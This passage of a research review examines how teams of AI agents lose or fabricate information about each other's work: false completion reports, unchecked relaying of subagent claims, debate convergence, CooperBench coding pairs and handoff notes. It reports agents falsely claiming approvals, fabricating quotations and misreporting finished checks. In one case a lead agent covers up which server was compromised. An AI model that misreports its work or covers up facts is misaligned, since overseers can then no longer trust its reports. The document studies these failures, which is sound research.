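All the lead agents could see a directory of their teammates, but the wording of the task predicted whether they contacted them. Lead agents usually asked for the documents their teammates held when the instructions named those documents, but often didn't ask when the instructions didn't mention that information was missing. Some gave a reason for not asking, such as that the listed agents had "no role in this deliverable". In 46 runs, a lead agent in Codex neither sent messages nor mentioned its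 teammates.

### Approvals that never happened

In a contract negotiation, a specialist told its lead agent that the terms were "Approved and filed". The lead agent had found no approval where one should have been. Agents often falsely claimed to have filed something in these negotiations, though no rate was reported.

Agents sometimes challenge each other's claims successfully. In one case, an agent presented model-generated text as exact quotations from the website of FIFA, football's governing body. After a teammate objected, the agent admitted that it had overclaimed and had cited a web address that wasn't in the material it received.

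Some reports of partly finished work were also accurate. An agent that controlled a company's stock system told its coordinator that a production order showed three units made but the stock count was still zero. It explained that the software had cancelled the last step, and asked permission before repairing it. The coordinator could tell from this report which part of the work was missing.

### Contradictions without consequences

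An agent can also notice that a claim is false and still repeat it. In one security exercise, an intruder had compromised the server vpn-gw-2. The lead agent, which had private instructions to cover this up, announced that it had isolated vpn-gw-1. An analyst agent objected that its own records pointed to vpn-gw-2 and asked the lead agent to isolate that server, but the lead agent refused. In the text of its report, the analyst named vpn-gw-2 and noted that its isolation was unconfirmed, but it entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated server.

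In an online-market scenario, a seller claimed that a parcel had been delivered. The buyer's evidence showed that it had gone to the wrong address. The agent deciding the dispute noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers, so it refused to pay the seller. But it accepted the seller's statement that the destination postcode matched the order, even though the seller's own filed record contained a different postcode. It therefore refused the buyer a refund as well.

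These cases suggest that detecting a false claim is only part of the problem. Both agents had enough evidence to doubt what they had been told. The analyst had worked out the truth but lacked the authority to correct the work, while the other agent applied its rules to a fact it had not checked.

### No agent went back to the source

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found no run in which an agent reopened a document or repeated a query to check a teammate's factual claim. Agents did sometimes redo calculations. For example, two negotiating agents compared their terms line by line before filing, and the buyer's agent did the arithmetic independently.

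A check might have corrected the false report of no web access mentioned at the start. The team had to find the winner of the 2026 World Cup, and only one agent could reach the web. After its built-in browsing tool failed twice, it told the others that it had no access. In another run, an agent in the same position fetched the page with a basic command and found the answer. The first team scored 0 and the second scored 1. A teammate could have asked the first agent what it had tried, or suggested another method.

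Agents checked a teammate's work where the procedure required it. In one release task, a trainer agent submitted a model file, and a release agent had to test whether the file produced the expected numbers. The first version was off by nearly 14. The release agent approved the file only after further attempts, when the differences had fallen to zero in two successive rounds. In another task, an engineering agent declined to write its own approval because the procedure reserved approval for a separate agent.

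The agents in these experiments had isolated containers, so an agent often couldn't open the document behind a teammate's claim. It could ask again or ask someone else, but it couldn't look for itself, as agent B can by looking at the table in the migration example. Agents might check more often in a shared workspace, so these results don't show that agents in teams generally never check.

The false approval also seems to conflict with the claim that nobody checked. The lead agent had found no approval record, so it had presumably looked for one. The researchers don't say when it looked. If it looked before the specialist's report arrived, it wasn't checking the report.

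The taxonomy paper acknowledges that its automated tagging may have missed failures. The same tagging could have missed a rare check on a teammate among the 2,500 runs. The paper makes claims only about which failures occur, not how often, and it can't fully separate the effect of a model from that of the software it ran in. The taxonomy is therefore good evidence that agents can fail in these ways, but only rough evidence that checks on teammates are rare.

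### When several agents answer the same question

Assigning several agents to one question might make up for the lack of checking, since each can compare its answer with the others'. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* with debates in which several agents answered a question on medicine, finance, programming or another subject, read one another's answers, and could revise their own over several rounds.

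Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. The researchers used the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round to build a taxonomy with six main categories. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200 debates.

About 95% of the failed debates involved a failure to recover from an error. That figure sounds dramatic but is close to inevitable, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has by definition not recovered from its errors. The comparison with 500 successful debates tells us more:

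| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping to a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were as common in successful debates as in failed ones. In the failed debates, however, the agents settled on a wrong answer together, often in the second round, when they first saw what the others had said. After agreeing too early, they were also more likely than usual to ignore a tool's result.

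Access to evidence helped much more than additional agents did. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting agents look up documents reduced the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority.

These debates only partly resemble a handoff, because the agents all worked on the same question and none depended on a teammate's account of work it hadn't seen. The debates also used open-weight models, some with as few as 3 billion parameters. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a second agent's agreement confirms a completion claim, unless that agent has looked at the work.

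### When each agent holds half the facts

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, came closer to a handoff by giving two agents different information. They split each of 32 puzzles, such as mazes and scheduling problems, into two parts, neither of which was enough to solve it. Two copies of the same model each received one part and exchanged messages until one declared the puzzle solved. Each of 11 models attempted every puzzle 50 times, producing 17,600 conversations.

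The "collaboration tax" is the score lost by dividing the puzzle:

tax = (score of one agent with the whole puzzle) − (score of two agents with one part each)

On average, pairs of agents scored about 28% less than a single agent. When one agent received both parts of a puzzle separately and had to combine them, it kept between 93% and 99% of its score, so most of the pairs' loss came from the exchange between agents.

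Sun and colleagues divide a successful exchange into four stages:

1. In grounding, every fact an agent states comes from its own part of the puzzle or from its partner's messages.
2. In querying, at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
3. In integration, an agent writes out the combined picture before proposing an answer.
4. In re-derivation, the agent that receives the answer works through it again before either accepts it.

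Two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these. In one maze, for example, an agent wrote out a combined map that marked one square as a wall. It then proposed a route through that square, said the square was open, and declared the puzzle solved in the same message, so its partner had no chance to point out the contradiction.

The researchers then added an instruction for each of the four stages to the agents' prompts. With all four instructions, the pairs recovered 38% of the lost score. Removing the instruction to re-derive the partner's answer cut the recovery to 10%, the largest drop from removing any single instruction. This is experimental evidence that agents check each other too little by default and that simply telling them to check can help, at least on puzzles.

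However, redoing another agent's reasoning doesn't catch errors in the facts it starts from. On a street map, one agent swapped rows and columns and gave its partner a list with the walls in the wrong places. The partner checked the proposed route step by step and found it consistent with the list. It couldn't see the walls itself and never questioned the list. Like the negotiating agents who redid each other's arithmetic, it checked the reasoning without checking the facts. Agent B would make the same mistake if it confirmed that 6,000 and 4,000 make 10,000 without counting the records in the table.

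### Passing on what a subagent said

When a lead agent trusts a subagent's report, the user may receive the claim with no sign that it came from a subagent. The OverclaimBench experiment with subagents couldn't show whether this had happened. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 provides more direct evidence but few details.

Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions and look for omissions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyse teams and subagents in future.

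The card doesn't say how often this happens or whether the relayed claims were false. The evidence is also second-hand, since Mythos 5 was summarizing measurements the company hasn't published. In September, the company's audit still covered teams of agents poorly.

Opus 5 is inclined to check its own work. Elsewhere in the July card, Anthropic describes giving an early version of the model two attempts at a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. It spent so long on elaborate checks that one attempt produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single attempt. Three runs are too few for firm conclusions, but they suggest that a model can check its own work excessively and still pass on a subagent's claims unchecked. Making the model more cautious might therefore increase the excessive checking without getting it to verify what subagents report.

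### Do these studies measure beliefs?

Agents' behaviour is evidence of what they believe, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. An agent that repeats a finished step may know the step is finished but distrust the result, or it may be stuck in a loop. An agent that stops too early may think the task is complete, or it may have reached its turn limit. MAST assigns one label to each behaviour, regardless of what the agent believed.

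The taxonomy of agents with private files has better evidence, because the researchers could compare a claim with the containers' records. That comparison can show that a claim was false, but not that the agent believed it. In the security exercise, for example, someone who read only the form would think the analyst had accepted the wrong server, although the analyst's written explanation named the right one.

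The absence of a check is even harder to interpret. An agent may skip one because it trusts its teammate, because it has doubts but sees no way to resolve them, or because it never considers the question. The four stages in *The Collaboration Tax* don't distinguish these cases, since they describe what agents wrote. Those descriptions also involve judgement, and the automated labels agreed only moderately with human experts' labels on whether an agent had really re-derived an answer (kappa = 0.51).

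Researchers could measure beliefs more directly by asking agents for the status of each task, as they could with doctors after a sign-out. But the question might prompt an agent to check something it would otherwise have ignored, and its answer might not match what it does next.

Researchers could also keep the agent the same and change the state of the work. In the migration example, agent B would receive the same message, "customer table migrated", in every run, but the new table would hold all 10,000 records in half of the runs and only 6,000 in the other half. If B deleted the old table equally often in both halves, its decision would depend on the message and not on the table. Hu and Ramachandran's experiment with outdated conclusions used similar logic, keeping the evidence fixed and changing the notes that came with it. None of the taxonomies includes such a test.

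## Why do agents lose track of work a teammate has really done?

Agents that accept teammates' claims unchecked can also make the opposite mistake and act as if a teammate's finished work didn't exist. Sometimes the teammate never reported the work, a problem computer scientists were studying by 1990. In other cases the teammate reported it clearly, but the agent went ahead as though it had received no message.

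### The duty to tell the team

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, distinguish a team from people who merely act at the same time. Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate by following signs and rules.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes driver A leading driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does. This arrangement can easily fail. B may recognize the road, consider the job done and pull over to enjoy the scenery, so that A is no longer leading anyone. Or B may stop because of car trouble, and A may drive on, wrongly concluding that B now knows the way.

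To prevent this, the theory of joint intention gives an agent a new goal when it privately learns that the old one has been reached. Let p be the shared goal, such as "the records are in the new table". BEL(x, p) means that agent x believes p, and MB(x, y, p) means that x and y mutually believe it, with the same endless layers as common knowledge. ◇p means that p is true at some point from now on, and □¬p means that p will never be true. Agent x has p as a "weak goal" in any of three situations:

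| What x believes | What x wants | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| x doesn't believe that p is true yet | p to become true | ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) |
| p is true | x and y to believe this mutually | BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)) |
| p can never be true | x and y to believe this mutually | BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)) |

Two agents have a joint persistent goal when they mutually believe three things: that p is not yet true, that both want it to become true, and that each will keep it at least as a weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true or never will be. (They may also stop once they mutually believe that the reason for the goal has gone.) With MG for the mutual goal and WMG for the mutual belief that each has the weak goal, the definition without that escape clause is:

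JPG(x, y, p) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL[MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p), WMG(x, y, p)]

An agent that privately discovers that p is true must therefore stay committed to making this mutually believed. In the migration example, A's job doesn't end when the last record arrives, because B still has to find out. Until then, B can assume that A is either working on the copy or trying to report on it. Silence therefore means the job isn't finished, whereas on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* it meant the ship was ready for sea. Levesque and colleagues add that a party to a contract must be prepared to show that the work is done, which is why contracts normally name concrete deliverables.

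The theory has two gaps that matter for handoffs. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief, but the two generals could not, because their messages might get lost. The duty to report also depends on what an agent believes, so an agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will sincerely tell its teammates that it has.

### When a message is worth sending

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that joint intention theory doesn't specify when or how agents should communicate. In a system built by Nick Jennings, agents report that a goal is finished as soon as they believe it is. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes a more selective system called STEAM.

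Tambe's agents piloted simulated helicopters in military training exercises. In an early version, they followed coordination rules that programmers had written for particular situations, and the teams kept failing in situations nobody had foreseen. In one run, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid but didn't tell the others, so they planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. In another, the company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside.

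With STEAM, each pilot keeps its private beliefs separate from its record of what the team mutually believes. A team task can end only through a change to the team record. If a pilot privately learns that a task is finished, impossible or pointless, and the team record doesn't show this, STEAM determines whether the pilot should message the team. The message also includes details the next task requires, such as the position and direction of an enemy tank.

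Reporting everything would clog the radio and could help an enemy find the helicopters. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. Let B be the value to the team of ending the task properly, Cc the cost of communicating, τ the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, and Cmt the cost of the resulting miscoordination. A pilot that sends the message can expect B − Cc, and one that stays silent can expect B − τ·Cmt. It should send the message when:

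τ·Cmt > Cc

Suppose there is a 10% chance that agent B hasn't noticed that the copy is finished, in which case it would waste 60 minutes copying everything again. Saying nothing would then waste six minutes on average, so a one-minute report is worth sending. In clear weather, Tambe's pilots don't announce that they have reached a point on the route, because their teammates can probably see this and missing it would do little harm. They do announce enemy tanks, because even a small chance that a teammate hasn't seen one is dangerous.

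A pilot may also be unsure whether the task is really over. Tambe adds δ, the probability that it is, and Cn, the nuisance cost of wrongly telling the team to stop. The pilot should now announce the end of the task when:

δ·τ·Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ)·Cn

When the pilot is certain, δ is 1 and this becomes the first rule. When it is very unsure, a firm announcement may do more harm than good, so STEAM sends a weaker message that the task may be under threat. In the migration, the equivalent would be "the script has stopped, but I haven't counted the records".

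Tambe compared the STEAM team with a cautious team that reported everything and a reckless team that reported very little. The cautious team completed its missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because a pilot left out a necessary report. The STEAM team adapted to its conditions and began announcing points on the route when visibility was poor.

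STEAM used only rough values of low, medium and high, and people had to supply many of them. It estimated τ by assuming that pilots in the same place can see the same things. AI agents in separate workspaces can see almost none of each other's work, so τ would be close to 1, and sending a message takes them little effort. They should therefore report nearly everything that matters to a teammate, according to Tambe's rule. But the rule also assumes that a teammate knows a fact once an agent has sent it, which is a poor assumption for language models.

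### Working out progress from behaviour

An agent can sometimes learn about a teammate's work without any message, by watching what the teammate does. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, applied this to the simulated helicopters. In one exercise, two attack helicopters had to land at a certain point while a scout flew on. One attacker's sensor failed, so it didn't realize the team had reached that point. It flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar failures. The agents noticed none of them, although people watching the simulation usually noticed quickly. Each agent believed that the others were coordinating with it because it had heard nothing to the contrary.

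Their method gives the agents some of this ability:

1. The lost attacker lists the team plans that would explain what each teammate is doing. A landed helicopter may be carrying out "wait at the point" or "halt on orders", but not "fly the route".
2. It compares these plans with its own. It is still flying the route, so the two attackers are no longer following the same team plan.
3. It works out what the other must believe. If the other attacker has switched to waiting at the point, it must believe that the team has arrived.
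4. The lost attacker can now adopt that belief and land, or ask the other pilot about it.

Different plans can look the same to an observer. The scout, for example, flies forward whether or not it has noticed the point. The observer can choose the explanation in which teammates agree most, or the one in which they disagree most. Kaminka and Tambe tried both methods on the eight possible combinations of working and failed sensors. In six of those combinations, the three pilots were following different plans.

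| Method | Disagreements missed, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker watches and assumes agreement | 2 | 0 |
| One attacker watches and assumes disagreement | 0 | 2 |
| All three watch and assume agreement | 0 | 0 |

They prove that no fixed rule based only on how much the agents seem to agree can always avoid both errors for a single observer. But the observer can consider both explanations and ask its teammates only when one implies a problem and the other doesn't. In this exercise, it would have asked in four of the eight cases. When everyone watches, the scout notices the two disagreements that the attacker misses, because the attackers visibly land or fly depending on their plan. Having everyone watch works only if, for any two plans the team might confuse, at least one member behaves visibly differently.

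Watching can't reveal an error that everyone shares. In one of the eight cases, all three pilots fly past the point without noticing. The method correctly finds no disagreement among them, although all three are wrong about where they are.

### Two agents and two copies of the code

Coding agents that work on separate copies of a program can't watch each other like this. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well such agents work together, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software projects. In each task, two agents start from the same code and add one feature each. An agent sees only the description of its own feature and can't open its partner's files. It can send its partner messages in ordinary language, which appear in the partner's prompt at the next step.

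The two features are always compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. When the agents finish, software merges their changes, and a small language model helps resolve trivial clashes such as different formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
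|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues put the leading pairs' success rate at 25%, roughly half that of one agent with the same workload. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

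The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, but this didn't help them succeed. On average across the five models, pairs solved 17.1% of tasks with messages and 17.6% without, a difference too small to be meaningful. Messages did reduce clashes between the two agents' changes for most models. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of pairs had a clash, compared with 52% when neither did.

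Khatua and colleagues attribute this to the agents mostly discussing where to edit and saying little about what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend the same function and exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent reported a new setting as on by default when it should have been off, and neither noticed the mistake.

The instructions required every agent to send a final status update before it stopped. This is close to the duty in Cohen and Levesque's theory, but these agents only had to send a message, while a member of a team with a joint persistent goal must keep trying until its partner believes the message.

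### What went wrong between partners

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42% of the failures to "expectation", meaning that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if that work wasn't happening. Another 32% involved broken commitments, and 26% involved poor communication, such as a direct question that received no answer.

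In the main example of an expectation failure, agent A announced that it would edit prompts.py and call a function that agent B was writing. B said exactly where it would insert a list that the function needed. Although each had told the other what it needed to know, A wrote its changes as though B's code wouldn't be there, and the merge failed.

In the main example of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104, to run before anything else in a function. It later reported that the check was finished. The partner believed the report and built on it, but the merged program didn't contain the check. The partner couldn't have looked for the check because it couldn't open the workspace containing the code, and the message didn't include the new lines.

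In the first example, an agent ignored a true statement about a teammate's work, and in the second, an agent believed a false one. But the 42% doesn't measure how often agents think finished work is unfinished, because the category also includes work that a partner had only announced. The researchers also had to infer the causes from messages and code. The figure represents just 21 of the 50 runs, and if those runs were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%.

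Finished work can also disappear during the merge. In one task, agent A added functions for registering filters. Agent B rewrote the class around them and predicted the changes would combine cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but A's functions were missing from the result. Anyone who believed A's functions were in place would have been right until the merge.

### Do agents trust their partners too little?

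Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may explain the expectation failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since a user may be trying to mislead them. An agent in a separate workspace can't verify anything its partner says about the code, so the same caution might lead it to disregard true reports. They call this the "trust paradox" and offer it as a hypothesis, without testing it directly.

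Much of the other evidence fits poorly with the idea that agents are generally reluctant to trust teammates. Agents with private files accepted teammates' false statements without checking the source. In CooperBench itself, the broken commitments did damage because the partner believed a claim it couldn't verify. Reluctance to trust should have protected agents in both situations, and more trust would probably have increased the damage from the broken commitments.

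Some agents also duplicated work they knew about. In one task, A had to add a pattern for recognizing a type of identifier, and it warned B that a second copy would cause a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's part. B's version of the pattern was wrong, and the merge kept it. In the task with the wrong default setting, an agent also added its partner's setting alongside its own to avoid a clash. These agents apparently understood what their partners were doing and duplicated it in a misguided attempt to avoid merge problems.

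An agent may also believe a message and then fail to use it, like the models in *STALE* that recognized an outdated memory and still relied on it. This mistake is easy to make in CooperBench. Suppose B reads that A has added a function at line 50, but every time B opens its own copy of the file, the function isn't there. B may go back to working from its own copy even if it never doubted A's message.

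The closest to a direct test is an undated report from CooperBench that compares two ways of helping agents coordinate. Pairs with a "trust-prompt" passed 32% of their tasks and had conflicts in 24%, while pairs with a shared document passed 20% and had conflicts in 38%. This seems to support the hypothesis, but the report doesn't give the wording of the prompt or a result for pairs with no help. Without that baseline, the difference could have arisen because the prompt improved coordination or because the shared document harmed it.

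A better experiment would give agents the same report whether or not the work was finished, as in the migration test, and tell only some of them to trust their partners. If distrust causes the expectation failures, this instruction should reduce duplicated work after true reports and lead more agents to rely on false ones. If agents instead forget what they have read, a reminder just before they edit the code should help, even without telling them to trust their partners.

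### Keeping track of what a partner knows

"Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what someone else believes or intends. An agent needs some of this ability to avoid redoing a teammate's work, because it has to remember what the teammate has changed and what the teammate knows about its own changes.

Researchers tried to support this ability in language models before coding agents were common. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Huao Li and colleagues, 2023), agents playing a cooperative text game sometimes lost track of the state of the task. Giving them a written record of their beliefs improved their play and their judgements about what teammates knew. STEAM's separate record of the team's beliefs had a similar purpose in 1997.

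Khatua and colleagues cite several later tests. ToMBench, FANToM and SoMi-ToM found that language models were much worse than people at reasoning about others' beliefs. SyncBench (2025) examines coding agents whose understanding of a project no longer matches its current state. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models able to solve a problem alone did worse when solving it with a partner. These results are consistent with poor tracking of teammates, but they don't isolate it. A model might answer a question about someone's beliefs correctly and still lose track of a partner's progress during a hundred steps of programming.

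### Pairs that share their work

A shared record could spare each agent from remembering its partner's progress. CooperBench (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 in a full run published that May. Some pairs shared their code through Git, a system that stores and combines versions of files. Others had a shared task list, a scratchpad, and a lead agent that merged the two features.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
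|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| Two equal partners sharing code through Git | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| A lead and a member, with task list and scratchpad | 390 of 636 (61%) |
| The same team without formal requests and responses | 403 of 651 (62%) |

Two agents with a lead and shared records can do slightly better than one agent, though they took longer, so the first CooperBench results don't show that pairs always do worse. The lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member had finished, about as long as the member's whole task took.

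Teams did much worse without the shared records. In a smaller experiment of about 50 tasks, the full team passed 31, teams without the task list passed 20, and teams without the scratchpad passed 15. But members also exchanged code through the scratchpad, so removing it took away much more than news of a partner's progress. A status list seems to help equal partners too. In a second CooperBench report from May 2026, adding one to Git raised their success from 20 of 48 tasks to 25 of 50, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

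Dropping the formal requests and responses saved time without reducing success. The lead had used them partly to chase the member to mark items as "done" on the status list, which apparently added little when the lead could already collect the member's code and test it.

Sharing code also created a new way to lose finished work. In 32% of the pairs that used Git, both agents ended up with identical changes. After pulling in each other's work, they had settled on the solution for one feature and lost the other, even though each agent could see what its partner had done.

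CooperBench makes cooperation unusually hard because every pair of features shares at least some files, and usually all of them. A sensible manager would often divide the work differently. Most failures in the May run came from merged code that wouldn't run. The success rates therefore measure how well agents combine their changes, and false beliefs about a partner's work are only one reason agents fail.

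Newer models alone haven't removed the difficulty. *Relic* (September 2026) describes a system in which two agents each own a feature and neither is permanently in charge. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a Relic pair passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, a difference too small to show that either is better. Two agents using the same model in CooperBench's standard arrangement for equal partners passed only 13.

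## What is lost when one agent takes over another's unfinished work?

The paired agents in CooperBench worked at the same time, so a confused agent could send its partner a question. An agent that takes over unfinished work usually can't, because the first agent has stopped, perhaps because it crashed, ran out of time or filled its context window. The successor has to use whatever the first agent left behind to work out what it finished, what it tried without success, and what remains to be done.

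### What the successor receives

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) compares four things a successor agent may receive. In the migration example, suppose agent A stops after copying 6,000 of the 10,000 records, and agent B has to finish the copy and delete the old table.

| What B receives | What it contains | How it can mislead B |
|---|---|---|
| The files alone | Both tables and the script, as A left them | The new table is full of real customers and looks finished unless B counts them. Nothing shows what A tried. |
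| The full record | Every command A ran and every result | An error that A fixed an hour later looks like an open problem if B misses the fix. |
| A free summary | A's account in its own words | "Copy mostly complete" may be a guess, and A may leave out an attempt that failed. |
| A structured note | Entries under fixed headings | A warning that fits no heading disappears. An empty heading can mean "no problems" or "never checked". |

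### The cost of working it out again

KC and Budathoki took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems that users had reported in open-source software. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B began each task. The researchers interrupted it at up to three points, which were after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. They froze the files at each of the resulting 181 interrupted states. Three successor models each continued from every state four times, once with each kind of handoff, for a total of 2,172 runs.

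The term "handoff debt" refers to the extra work a successor does because the handoff gives it too little information. Effort was measured in events, which are the successor's actions and the results it gets back.

| Successor | Measure | Files alone | Full record | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| | Tasks solved | 46% | 52% | 51% | 51% |
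| Gemma | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| | Tasks solved | 43% | 49% | 44% | 44% |
| Devstral | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| | Tasks solved | 34% | 49% | 44% | 45% |

Giving the successor any account of the earlier work reduced the number of events it needed by 20% to 59%, not counting the work of writing the notes. Success rates improved less. The full record helped all three successors solve more tasks, but the two kinds of note made a statistically significant difference only for Devstral. The full record also made the successor's first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note, and the gap would grow on longer jobs.

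In 61 of the 181 states, the predecessor's code already passed the official tests. The successor only had to recognize this and leave the code working. Every prompt included a warning that the task might already be solved and an instruction to preserve good work. Even so, Devstral left the code failing in 14 of the 61 cases when it had only the files, compared with 4 when it also had a structured note and 1 when it had a summary. Qwen left it failing in 7 cases with only the files and 3 with a structured note. These are probably the best available figures on the harm from treating a predecessor's finished work as unfinished, although a successor could also recognize a correct fix and then break it while tidying up.

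Another 110 states needed more work. Successors with the files alone completed 14–24% of these, and the best kind of handoff raised this only slightly, to 24–28%.

No format was best for every task. In one task, only the successor with the full record succeeded. In another, only the structured note worked, because it named the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its partial fix. In a third, the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests. The successor with that note failed, while those with the summary or the full record succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw successors continue to pursue a dead end because they trusted the predecessor's interpretation instead of rechecking the code.

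### A later session that thinks the job is finished

An agent can also be its own successor. On a long project it fills its context window and starts a new session with no memory of the last one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, compares this to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift. (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.)

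Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of claude.ai from a short request. Early on, the agent tended to attempt too much at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session found the feature half built, with no explanation, and had to guess what had happened. Later, a new session would look around, "see that progress had been made, and declare the job done".

That later session could have been right about every feature it saw. It missed the features nobody had started, which left no trace in the files, so checking the existing work more carefully wouldn't have revealed them.

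Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session expand the user's request into a full list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai copy, and mark them all as failing. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for example, lists five test steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar, and ends with `"passes": false`. Each later session makes a limited amount of progress and updates a log for the next one.

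Because every feature starts as failing, finished work looks unfinished if a session crashes or doesn't update the list. The next session may waste some time on that work, but it won't skip a feature that hasn't been built. The list still depends on agents marking features honestly, and it won't include any feature that the first session didn't identify. Agents can also overwrite the list. The team stored it as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer that describes the method.

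This evidence comes from engineering experience, not a controlled experiment, and some of it is already out of date. In a March 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up work early when it thought its context was nearly full. Summarizing the conversation so that the same session could continue didn't solve this, but starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff did. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so Anthropic dropped the fresh starts and the handoffs they required.

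### Notes written from other notes

A long project may pass through many agents, each reading the previous agent's note and writing its own. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured what such a chain loses, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made one further move first. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to infer both from what happens.

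Each attempt, or "life", earns between 0 and 5 marks. The starting situation changes from one life to the next, so only the rules are worth passing on. The rules always fit in 300 characters, and every model scored at least 4.6 when it had a note written by the game's designer.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. In the chain, an agent received only a note of up to 300 characters from the agent before it. Let S be the score of an agent that knows nothing, M the score with full memory and R the score in the chain, with M and R averaged over the last four lives. The share of learning that the chain loses is:

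(M − R) / (M − S)

For GPT-6.1 Sol, S was 1.96, M was 4.41 and R was 3.77, so the chain lost 26% of the gain from memory (0.64 of 2.45 marks). Across six models, the loss ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life.

To find the cause, Liu ran two more kinds of chain on the ten games where each of three models had lost the most. These are the scores for GPT-6.1 Sol:

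| Arrangement | What the next player receives | What the note's writer can see | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent (M) | Its own memory | – | 4.24 |
| Chain with full record (F) | The record of every earlier life | – | 4.29 |
| Chain with notes from the record (C) | 300 characters | The record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
| Chain with notes from notes (R) | 300 characters | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |

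The total loss divides into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

Changing the agent caused no loss, since M − F is −0.05. Compressing the record into 300 characters reduced the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note, rather than from the record, reduced it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. The effect was smaller but still clear over all 56 games, where writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost.

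Liu's explanation is that some rules take several lives to notice. A lamp that blinks at an odd moment may mean nothing to the agent that sees it, so the agent leaves it out of the note. When the next agent sees a second odd blink, it has nothing to compare it with. The notes fit this account. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a correct fact was kept in the next note 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. False statements were rare, but the next writer repeated 60% of them and corrected 16%.

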